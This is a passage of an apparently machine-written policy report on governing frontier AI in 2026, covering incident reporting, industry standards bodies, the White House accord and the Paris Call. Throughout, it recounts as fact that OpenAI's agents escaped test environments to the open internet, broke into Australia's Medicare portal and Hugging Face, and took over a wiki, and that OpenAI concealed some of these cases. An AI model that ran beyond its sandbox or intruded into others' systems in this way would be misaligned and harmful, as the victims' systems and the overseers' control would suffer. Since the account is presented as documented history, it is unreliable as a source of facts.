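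Medicare is a harder case. Services Australia rated the impact "low", so the break-in may not have been serious enough to require a report under the EU Code. If it was, OpenAI should have reported it by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to Brussels, not Canberra. California's definition probably would not have covered the break-in, since the agent injured nobody and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

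None of the other rules in the table would have helped much. New York's law had not taken effect. Korea's article 32 sets no deadline for reporting a single event. China's cybersecurity rules cover networks in China, and even an Australian version of them would have failed, because an agency cannot report a break-in within hours if it has not noticed it. The Hiroshima Code calls for reports to governments, but OpenAI could claim that its email of 10 September was such a report.

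### The OECD's definitions and common form

In 2024 the OECD published definitions meant to give governments a shared vocabulary. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and related legal protections, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Either can be "serious", depending on how grave the actual or possible harm is.

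The 2026 events fit these terms fairly well. The models' escape to the open internet in May was a hazard. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents downloaded source code, was an incident if the loss counts as harm to property. The Medicare case could be either. The agent read files it should not have seen, but it reportedly broke no Australian law, and nobody has shown that it harmed anyone. If a rule required reports only of incidents, there would be room to argue about whether this case had to be reported. Covering serious hazards as well would reduce that room.

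In February 2025 the OECD followed the definitions with a common reporting framework of 29 criteria in eight groups. The groups cover basic facts about the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model, its task, and any other relevant information. An official in Canberra could compare a report from Seoul with one from Brussels if both used the same fields for severity, type of harm and the system's degree of autonomy.

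The framework is a form, so it does not specify who must fill it in, by when, or where to send it. It also covers every kind of AI, including a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical device. Governments would have to choose the few criteria that a frontier developer can complete within days and leave the rest for a later report.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. Besides the choice between incident and hazard, the experts also disagreed on whether a definition should include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as fraud with a fake video, and gradual effects on society, such as job losses. A standard for frontier developers could include misuse when it causes severe harm. It should leave out job losses, because nobody can say when a developer should report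 them.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Part of the difficulty is that people expect one channel to do several jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to separate them in May 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses three terms:

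- Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions, so that companies, researchers and governments can learn about threats before anything goes wrong.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it, often under great time pressure.

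The Forum warns that a channel built for one purpose may work badly for another. Companies will share less if sharing a new way of bypassing safeguards triggers a legal duty to report it. And a law that requires companies to send reports does not give an agency the staff to act on them.

Both summer cases support the last warning. OpenAI's email reached the Australian government, but the portal stayed online for another five days. Hugging Face had trouble responding because commercial AI models' guardrails blocked its staff's requests to analyse the attack, so they used a Chinese model instead, according to NDTV Profit. A developer that learns its model is attacking someone should therefore file a report and also give the victim a person to call, its own logs and, where needed, a model that will help analyse the attack.

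The Forum's members would have to make the reports, so the Forum has an interest in a narrow reporting duty. It recommends precise definitions, written with advice from the companies concerned, and voluntary sharing of information about near misses. The distinction between the three jobs is still useful, even for governments that want a broader duty.

### What a common scheme would have to settle

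Severity is the most contentious point because the company usually assesses it first. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI knew about the takeover but did not disclose it, and later said it was not a security incident. The article also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some cases, including a break-in at RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after outsiders had made them public.

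I think the trigger should be that a model entered or changed someone else's system without permission, because that leaves less room for judgement. It would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, and probably the wiki one, whatever the damage. The company would have to report every such incident, and severity would decide how fast it must report and how many governments it must tell. Weapons, theft of weights and physical harm would need separate triggers.

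Near misses need a different rule. Participants in London suggested compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings, which is close to the Forum's position. But under that rule, OpenAI would not have had to report its May discovery, which was probably the most useful warning of the summer. A compromise would be to require companies to log escapes from test environments and send regulators a summary every three months. California already requires summaries of internal risk assessments on roughly that schedule.

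The duty should also cover training, testing and internal use, because both break-ins involved models running inside OpenAI, without the safeguards that customers get.

Both the affected country and the developer's home government need notice. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed in a 1986 convention to notify countries that a nuclear accident might affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI version would have to put the first duty on companies, because they usually know before their governments do. Each country would name one office, staffed at all hours, and developers would have to report incidents to it. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive had met Australia's deputy prime minister earlier in September, about a week before the email.

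An incident involving Hugging Face could affect many countries, because developers all over the world use it. A developer can't negotiate separately with each country affected. A shared mailbox that forwards one standard notice to every participating office would solve this, and an existing body such as the OECD could run it.

Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the break-in without mutual agreement. That is sensible while the weakness is unfixed, but it would let either side delay publication indefinitely. A common rule could keep the notice confidential until the victim has fixed the flaw, and require a public summary within, say, 90 days.

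### Liability, leaks and too many reports

A company that reports an unauthorised break-in gives prosecutors evidence against itself. The experts in London saw this as a serious problem because disclosure brings legal liability, regulatory scrutiny and reputational damage, so punitive rules can discourage it. Australia faces this conflict because it plans to make companies report such incidents and is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent them.

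The usual answer is to protect those who report promptly. In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI rule could likewise reduce fines for timely reports and increase them for concealment, without limiting victims' right to compensation. Australia reportedly expects to give timely reporters some protection. According to *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they support compulsory reporting, so the companies most exposed seem to find the risk acceptable.

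Reports can also help attackers. OpenAI's email explained that anyone could make the server carry out instructions without a password, and the portal stayed online after the email arrived, so anyone else who read that inbox would have had a useful hint. That risk is a strong reason to report carefully. It does little to justify not reporting, since the flaw would have stayed open longer if OpenAI had said nothing. The first notice needs only the affected system, the date, the severity and a contact, and technical details can follow over a secure connection. A developer might still withhold details from a government it suspects would exploit the flaw, which is a reason to notify the victim separately.

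The third worry is the volume of reports. Developers run billions of agent tests, and the Forum argues that broad definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones. That would happen if developers had to report every disobeyed instruction. Limiting the duty to events that affect outsiders would produce far fewer reports, although nobody knows how many because companies have published only examples. OpenAI said its first six reports under the September scheme were an initial set and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

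The Forum also objects to deadlines so short that a company must guess at causes. The EU Code addresses this objection by providing for updates and a final report after the initial one. A company that knows its agent has entered a hospital's network can report the intrusion within 72 hours and explain its cause a month later.

### Channels in use by December 2026

Several channels for reporting incidents existed by the end of the year, but each covered only part of the problem. The EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services can receive reports that companies are required to send them. California's law lets the state pass reports on to its own agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign authorities. OpenAI was also working on a way to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express.

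Since March 2025, the Forum's members have shared information about flaws in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities under a voluntary agreement. The Forum claims that the first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements, but it gives no examples. No Chinese developer is a member. In May, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

In September more than 20 political leaders called for shared reporting of serious incidents, in the same statement that suggested a UN institution. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, for example, a direct line could keep Beijing from mistaking it for an attack by Washington. But governments can share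 only what they know, and in July OpenAI itself didn't know what its agents had done until days after the attack had ended.

Australia may be the first to set a rule with the Medicare case in mind. On 10 November its government accepted a review that recommended it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review set neither a rule nor a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), though some headlines described a new duty. Albanese promised national AI standards by the end of the year that would specify how companies must notify the government. Legislation is to follow in 2027, and the length of the reporting period is still undecided.

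## Autumn 2026: industry bodies and technical standards

Australia's promised law will not arrive before 2027, and most other governments are no faster. Meanwhile, the biggest developers have begun writing common rules for themselves. Such rules are voluntary at first but can become hard for a company to refuse.

### How a private standard comes to bind

A technical standard gains legal effect most directly when a law cites it. For example, a legislature might require "adequate" testing and name a technical document that defines it. A regulator can also accept a standard as proof of compliance, as the EU does with harmonised standards and, less firmly, with its Code of Practice. Proving compliance another way usually takes more work and carries more risk, so most companies follow the standard.

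Customers can have the same effect without government involvement. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote a data security standard that shops must accept by contract if they want to take cards. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A bank could go further and refuse to use a model whose developer has had no outside audit, and insurers could charge such a developer more. After an accident, a court deciding whether a company was careless may also consider whether it followed the industry's usual standard.

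Stock exchanges could also enforce a standard. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, an American exchange, has filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC, the US securities regulator. They would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting (Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, press release, 1 December 2026). An exchange's listing rules bind only the companies that list there, so a developer that disliked these could list elsewhere unless the larger exchanges adopted them too.

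None of these pressures works well on a developer that gives its weights away or uses its best model only internally, because it has no customer who can insist on a contract.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum has no power over its members. Its main products are technical reports and the information-sharing agreement of March 2025.

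The reports describe how companies carry out the steps in their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests of whether a model could increase risks to public safety, for example by helping with weapons or cyberattacks. It is intended as a snapshot of emerging practice across the field and does not describe any one company's methods. The Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the third report in the series, covers safeguards in the model and the surrounding system, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It documents the known limits of these safeguards but leaves out company-wide controls such as organisational security, risk governance and safety culture.

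A report like this is useful for drafting a standard because it records what several competitors consider feasible. It can't serve as the standard, since a reader who learns that members commonly filter training data still doesn't know how much filtering is enough or which members do it.

Only four of the twelve companies that Epoch AI credits with models above 10^25 FLOP are members of the Forum. The other eight are Inflection, Nvidia, xAI, Mistral, Aramco and the three Chinese developers on the list, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not members either. Chinese engineers can read the published reports, but the information-sharing agreement covers only members. If Google found a way around safeguards that also worked on Zhipu's models, the agreement would not require anyone to tell Zhipu.

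### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need top engineers and a great deal of computing power. That month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body, and argued that its design would decide whether it worked.

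Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held working-group meetings on an AI standards body from July onwards, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. The companies had first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Altman had already said that the leading laboratories would have to set up a standards body even without the government's support.

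The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, adds that it would turn the three companies' existing promises into specific, testable standards. This would be useful because many of those promises are vague. The companies had not decided whether the body would also test models itself. People involved in the plan doubted that the government's testing centre had the technical capacity and money to test the most advanced models. The companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about the job of chief executive.

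Most of these details come from unnamed sources. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, gave a launch target of late 2026 or early 2027. The companies had apparently not announced a launch by early December, so the authority is best treated as a plan.

The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA by law, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. The SEC supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. The companies have not explained what enforcement powers their authority would have, and without a law requiring membership, a developer could stay out or leave. The plan would then resemble FINRA only in that the industry pays for its own rulebook. The authority could still be worthwhile if large customers demanded certification,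 but it would depend on those customers to make developers comply.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Five days after The Information's report, executives of six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. These are the six companies that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and published a safety framework. No company from outside the United States signed.

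National Law Review sets out the accord's four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they act as intended) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
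3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and listed companies have long used a similar arrangement. This one would let a worried auditor raise concerns with someone other than the managers who want to release the model. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

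The accord creates no legal duty and no penalty, and it puts no agency in charge. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not define independence, so a company may choose and pay its own auditor, and it does not require the company to publish the audit or send it to the government. It sets no deadlines, although the president's AI task force later gave the companies until the end of December to hire their auditors. It is therefore weaker than the Illinois law, which makes audits compulsory.

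*Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile newsletter article, claims that every signatory already had all four layers and that the accord was weaker than what the companies had publicly demanded. The first claim is probably too strong. Seven of the twelve frameworks SaferAI graded scored zero on internal audit, so the second layer may be new for some signatories. The second claim is fairer, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been calling for binding rules.

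The accord suggests that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which may be its most consequential line. Such a law could fix the accord's main omissions by defining what counts as an independent auditor and requiring publication. It could also copy the companies' text unchanged, which would mean the companies had written their own regulation.

### Evaluators inside the company

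Anthropic had made a more demanding promise earlier in September. In an essay published on the 12th, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer over a long period. He committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would match this commitment.

An embedded evaluator could see things that a visiting auditor misses. A government institute usually gets a nearly finished model for a few weeks, whereas someone inside the company could read the logs while a model trains, watch how employees use it, and hear about a test that went wrong before the company has decided how to describe it. The break-ins of summer 2026, for example, happened during internal work.

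Long access also carries risks. Evaluators who spend a year beside a company's engineers, perhaps with the company paying them, may start to share its assumptions. The company could end the arrangement if the findings embarrassed it. An evaluator would need a fixed term, a right to publish or at least to inform a regulator, and protections against retaliation like those in the EU Code. It is unclear how far either company has got since September, or on what terms its evaluators would work.

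Evaluators may also become involved in legal cases. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, the Federal Trade Commission plans to demand testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which examined several of the incidents. An investigator benefits from a witness the company doesn't employ. But a company that expects its evaluator to testify may show it less, so a standard should specify the minimum access developers must give evaluators.

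### What ISO standards would add

These auditors and evaluators would check safety frameworks that developed separately from the risk-management standards of older industries, many of which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a 2025 Oxford memo by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with several international standards, including ISO 31000 (general risk management), ISO/IEC 23894 (which applies ISO 31000 to AI) and ISO 14971 (medical devices).

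| Step | What the standards call for | What the five frameworks mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | Accountable top managers, a separate oversight body and enough resources | Name a responsible person or group but say little about resources |
| Risk criteria | Decide first how to measure likelihood and consequences | Set capability thresholds in words, rarely with reasons |
| Identification | Search widely for causes, events and people affected | Start from a fixed list of catastrophic risks |
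| Analysis | Combine several methods to estimate likelihood and severity | Rely chiefly on tests of the model |
| Evaluation | Compare the risk with the criteria before and after adding safeguards | Compare the model's abilities with the thresholds, often once |
| Treatment | Justify the safeguards, check them and judge the remaining risk | List possible safeguards with little on how to apply them |

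The largest gap is between ability and risk. ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A framework typically asks whether a model can do something, such as help a novice make a weapon, but this doesn't establish how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. Ziosi and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether two thresholds in the same framework represent equal risks. A company might therefore be far stricter about biology than about hacking without intending to be.

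Aviation regulators set a numerical risk threshold of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can work towards that figure because they have decades of accident records and know how often parts fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI models helping someone cause a pandemic, so a precise number would be mostly guesswork. For now, a company should at least state its assumptions about likelihood and severity, even if it can only write "low" or "very high", and explain why it set the threshold where it did.

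The frameworks also contain things that the standards lack. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, and general risk standards rarely require outsiders to test a product under stress. Some companies run quick tests and follow up with deeper ones only if the results are worrying. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the general standards hardly mention it. A developer could follow ISO 31000 and still miss two of the five candidate duties.

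Formal standards also change more slowly than developers' own frameworks. ISO reviews each standard every five years, while Anthropic revised its framework several times in 2026. A formal standard that specified particular tests would soon be out of date. A standard could set out the six steps and leave the tests to a separate document that experts update more often.

### Guidance first, formal standards later

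No formal standard for frontier developers covers all five duties, and governments' work is still at an earlier stage. In October 2026 three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices apply when an AI agent, without instruction, undermines the limits its operator has set. The developer should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government. CAISI, the American testing centre, helped write the practices under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

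Britain's AI Security Institute took a similar approach in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, which sets out the practices and controls the institute considers most urgent. It mainly argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the methods developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a company is still building a model.

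The institute wants to work out best practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Starting with best practice is reasonable, since a committee can't standardise a control that nobody has tried. But it means a minimum standard adopted in 2027 would have to rely on guidance documents, company frameworks and the EU Code for its technical detail.

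### Who should write the rules?

Developers have a strong claim to a large role in drafting the standard. They have run more tests on frontier models than anyone else, and they know which safeguards fail in practice. They can also move quickly, since the Forum has produced usable reports within a few years of its founding.

Developers who write their own standards may write down what they already do and call it adequate. If three developers fund a standards body that also certifies their auditors, that body would have little reason to set a test that any of the three might fail. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan names Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the other critics. Developers could still contribute their knowledge by drafting the test methods, while a government, or a board on which they have no majority, chose the auditors and set the passing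 mark.

Competition law is another problem. It usually lets rivals agree on how to measure something, especially if the standard is open to every company. An agreement to delay releases is much riskier, because customers would lose products that the companies might otherwise have raced to sell. Amodei's essay also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, which comes close to such an agreement. American courts have protected securities self-regulators from some competition claims because the SEC supervises them. The Standards Authority gave up federal oversight, so it may also have lost some legal protection. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has already described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to *Incumbent Advantage*.

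Smaller companies share that suspicion. In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Cohere's own safety framework scored lowest in SaferAI's study, so it may benefit from looser rules, but his objection is still fair. A compute threshold would exempt most small companies from a legal minimum, but banks and insurers could still demand the same certificate from every supplier. An audit that costs OpenAI a trivial share of its revenue could be a serious expense for a start-up.

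Open-weight developers can't fully meet the accord's first layer, which includes monitoring during deployment, because they can't monitor a model that runs on other people's computers. A standard based on the accord would need an alternative for them, such as stricter testing before publication, or it would in effect favour closed models.

Developers outside the United States have no obvious way to take part in the process. The Standards Authority would begin with three American companies, and the Forum has only American members. An auditor whom Google helped to certify would struggle to gain access to Huawei, and American companies would be unlikely to accept one certified in Beijing. ISO is slower than these bodies, but the American, Chinese and European national standards organisations all take part in its work on AI. Methods that start in an industry forum would therefore have a better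 chance of reaching Chinese developers if ISO later adopted them with Chinese engineers taking part.

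## September to November 2026: what governments and companies signed

Twenty-two political leaders endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. Neither text is legally binding, and the American and Chinese governments signed neither.

### The Call for Control

The September text is less than a page long. The leaders refer to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. They then make three requests, according to the official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

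- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

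The signatory list dated 21 September has leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European. The other nine include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. All twelve developers on Epoch AI's list are based in the United States, China, France or Saudi Arabia, and none of those countries is on the signatory list, although the Commission already regulates the French developer Mistral. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India are also missing.

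The leaders want companies to put "mandatory" testing into their own protocols, but they don't mention a law or a penalty. A developer could therefore claim to have complied by making a test compulsory for its own engineers. No company signed the text, so it is only a request to them.

### The Paris Call and its conflicting lists

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting, which about 50 people attended in person or by video. It followed up on talks between leaders and AI companies at the June G7 summit in Évian. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but his government did not sign.

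The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' page, dated 10 November, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The Canadian list of six countries is safer to rely on than the ministry's list of nine, although the ministry's is more recent. The ministry's nine are exactly the countries whose leaders attended, France and the eight others named in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so the ministry may have confused attending with signing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, also counted six countries on the evening of 10 November. The other three signatures are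 unconfirmed. The text remained open to new signatories.

The Canadian list has ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Only Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI are among the twelve developers with the largest models. Four civil-society groups also signed, including SaferAI, which graded the companies' safety frameworks.

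Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Meta's absence is less surprising, because it had also refused the EU Code. Google had accepted both the Code and the Seoul commitments, which require more than the Paris Call does, so the Call's requirements were probably not why it didn't sign.

### What changed between September and November

| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
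| Testing before release | "Mandatory", in companies' own protocols | No explicit duty to test before release |
| Independent evaluation | Qualified evaluators get "sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incident reporting | Governments strengthen shared reporting of serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of common categories and timely sharing, including of early signs |
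| Shutdown | Human control as a principle, with no mechanism | Developers build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use |
| Disclosure | "Transparent safety protocols" | Abilities, limits and known risks, plus non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format |
| Enforcement | Explore an international institution | Oversight by national authorities, with no penalties |

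The largest retreat was on evaluation. In September the leaders wanted independent evaluation in every company's protocol. In Paris the developers agreed to support it "where appropriate", and then qualified this further with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that rarely lets outsiders test its models could argue that this is its existing practice.

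The comparison is a little unfair because the developers signed the Paris Call themselves, and it is easier for a prime minister to demand mandatory testing from companies than for a company to promise it. It is unclear who asked for the softer wording.

In a much firmer sentence of the Paris Call, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on the country. The AI Office already oversees Mistral. The American federal government has set no binding safety standard for frontier models, so for now the commitment adds little to what OpenAI and Anthropic must do at home.

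The Paris Call is stronger on shutdown. Developers commit to mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The break-ins of summer 2026 happened at those stages, which the Council of Europe treaty mostly leaves out and EU law may not cover. No earlier international text includes a comparable promise.

The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of a model whose weights the company has published or a thief has taken. It also doesn't specify when a company must use the mechanism. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to stop at a threshold but not to build a mechanism for stopping. A minimum standard would need both the mechanism and the threshold, as well as good monitoring, because OpenAI could not have shut down an attack that it hadn't noticed.

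The Paris signatories want to share "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. That phrase would cover a near miss such as the escape of OpenAI's models to the open internet in May. The September text does not clearly cover such cases. But the Paris signatories set no deadline for reports and name no office to receive them. They agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

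Three other additions could be useful:

- Signatories agree to put the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a shared public repository. If they do so, a regulator in Nairobi could compare models without asking each developer.
- Governments commit to secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

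The plan for an international institution disappeared. "Verification" is one of the agreed priorities in the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the Canadian version leaves the word out. Neither the September text nor the Paris Call includes a duty to protect model weights from theft.

### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the groups behind the red lines campaign, said that it does, according to Stanciuc. The text supports this view because it contains no capability thresholds, so signatories have not agreed on any level of risk that would stop a release. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. A signatory that never submitted anything to the repository would face only criticism.

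The French presidency says the declaration brings companies' commitments together for the first time to promote a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color. "For the first time" is somewhat overstated, because twenty companies, including Google, Meta and Zhipu, had already signed the Seoul commitments and agreed to set thresholds. But governments and companies did not sign the same text at Seoul, and a joint text makes it easier for each side to remind the other of what it promised.

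Supporters can also point to possible next steps. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise, according to Libnanews. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Her position fits a minimum standard fairly well, since each country could choose its own methods for meeting it.

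CeSIA has the stronger argument about the current text. SaferAI's signature suggests that some safety groups still consider a weak joint text more useful than none.

### OpenAI's standards and the Security Council

OpenAI published its proposal for global technical standards on 21 September, the same day as the leaders' Call for Control. The Call for Control would make testing before release mandatory, whereas OpenAI's proposal would leave that decision to each country.

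OpenAI has accepted compulsory testing in the United States. Its June blueprint for a federal law called for CAISI, the American testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The centre would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. OpenAI therefore objects mainly to a government veto and to making a review compulsory in every country.

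Much of the September proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems doing a growing share of the work of developing their successors. The company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. It called the Hugging Face break-in a preview of the risks but not a direct result of self-improvement.

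According to Constantin, OpenAI suggested three subjects for the standards. The first is how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company. The second is human oversight, such as which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person. The third is a common way to classify, track and report incidents, with shared severity levels.

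The first would give governments information that none of the five candidate duties clearly covers. But an outside evaluator would have to check the figures, because only the developer can easily measure how much of its research is automated. The third would fill an obvious gap, since current rules define a serious incident in different ways.

OpenAI wants the standards not to favour particular companies, countries or business models. It would build on safety institutes in ten countries, including India, Kenya and South Korea. The work would begin without China, which is not among the ten and is home to three of the twelve largest developers.

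Two days later, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. Altman and Amodei briefed it, according to the Associated Press. The council is the UN body best placed to impose a rule, because its decisions can bind every member state. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision, so a binding duty on developers would need the consent of both. The Paris signatories cite the meeting among the efforts they are building on, but take no specific rule from it.

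### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are dealing with each other separately. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). After a summit in Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The dialogue covers AI's risks and benefits, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

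One part of the agenda resembles a candidate duty. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before leaving for China in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, uses similar wording. Such an exchange could matter a good deal, because China is outside the international network of testing institutes and its compulsory tests mostly concern content. But it would be much weaker than an agreement requiring developers to run the tests.

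Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Chinese state account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement limits military use of AI but puts no duty on the companies that train models.

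On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody has explained what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. A day earlier, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

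These statements may be compatible, since Trump could accept a deal between two powers and still reject a rule written by many countries. In that case, a common standard might start as a short bilateral text that others join later. That would renew the complaint that developing countries must follow rules they did not write.

Rivalry between the United States and China limits how far a deal could go. In the same week, the American government tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

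### Who has agreed to what

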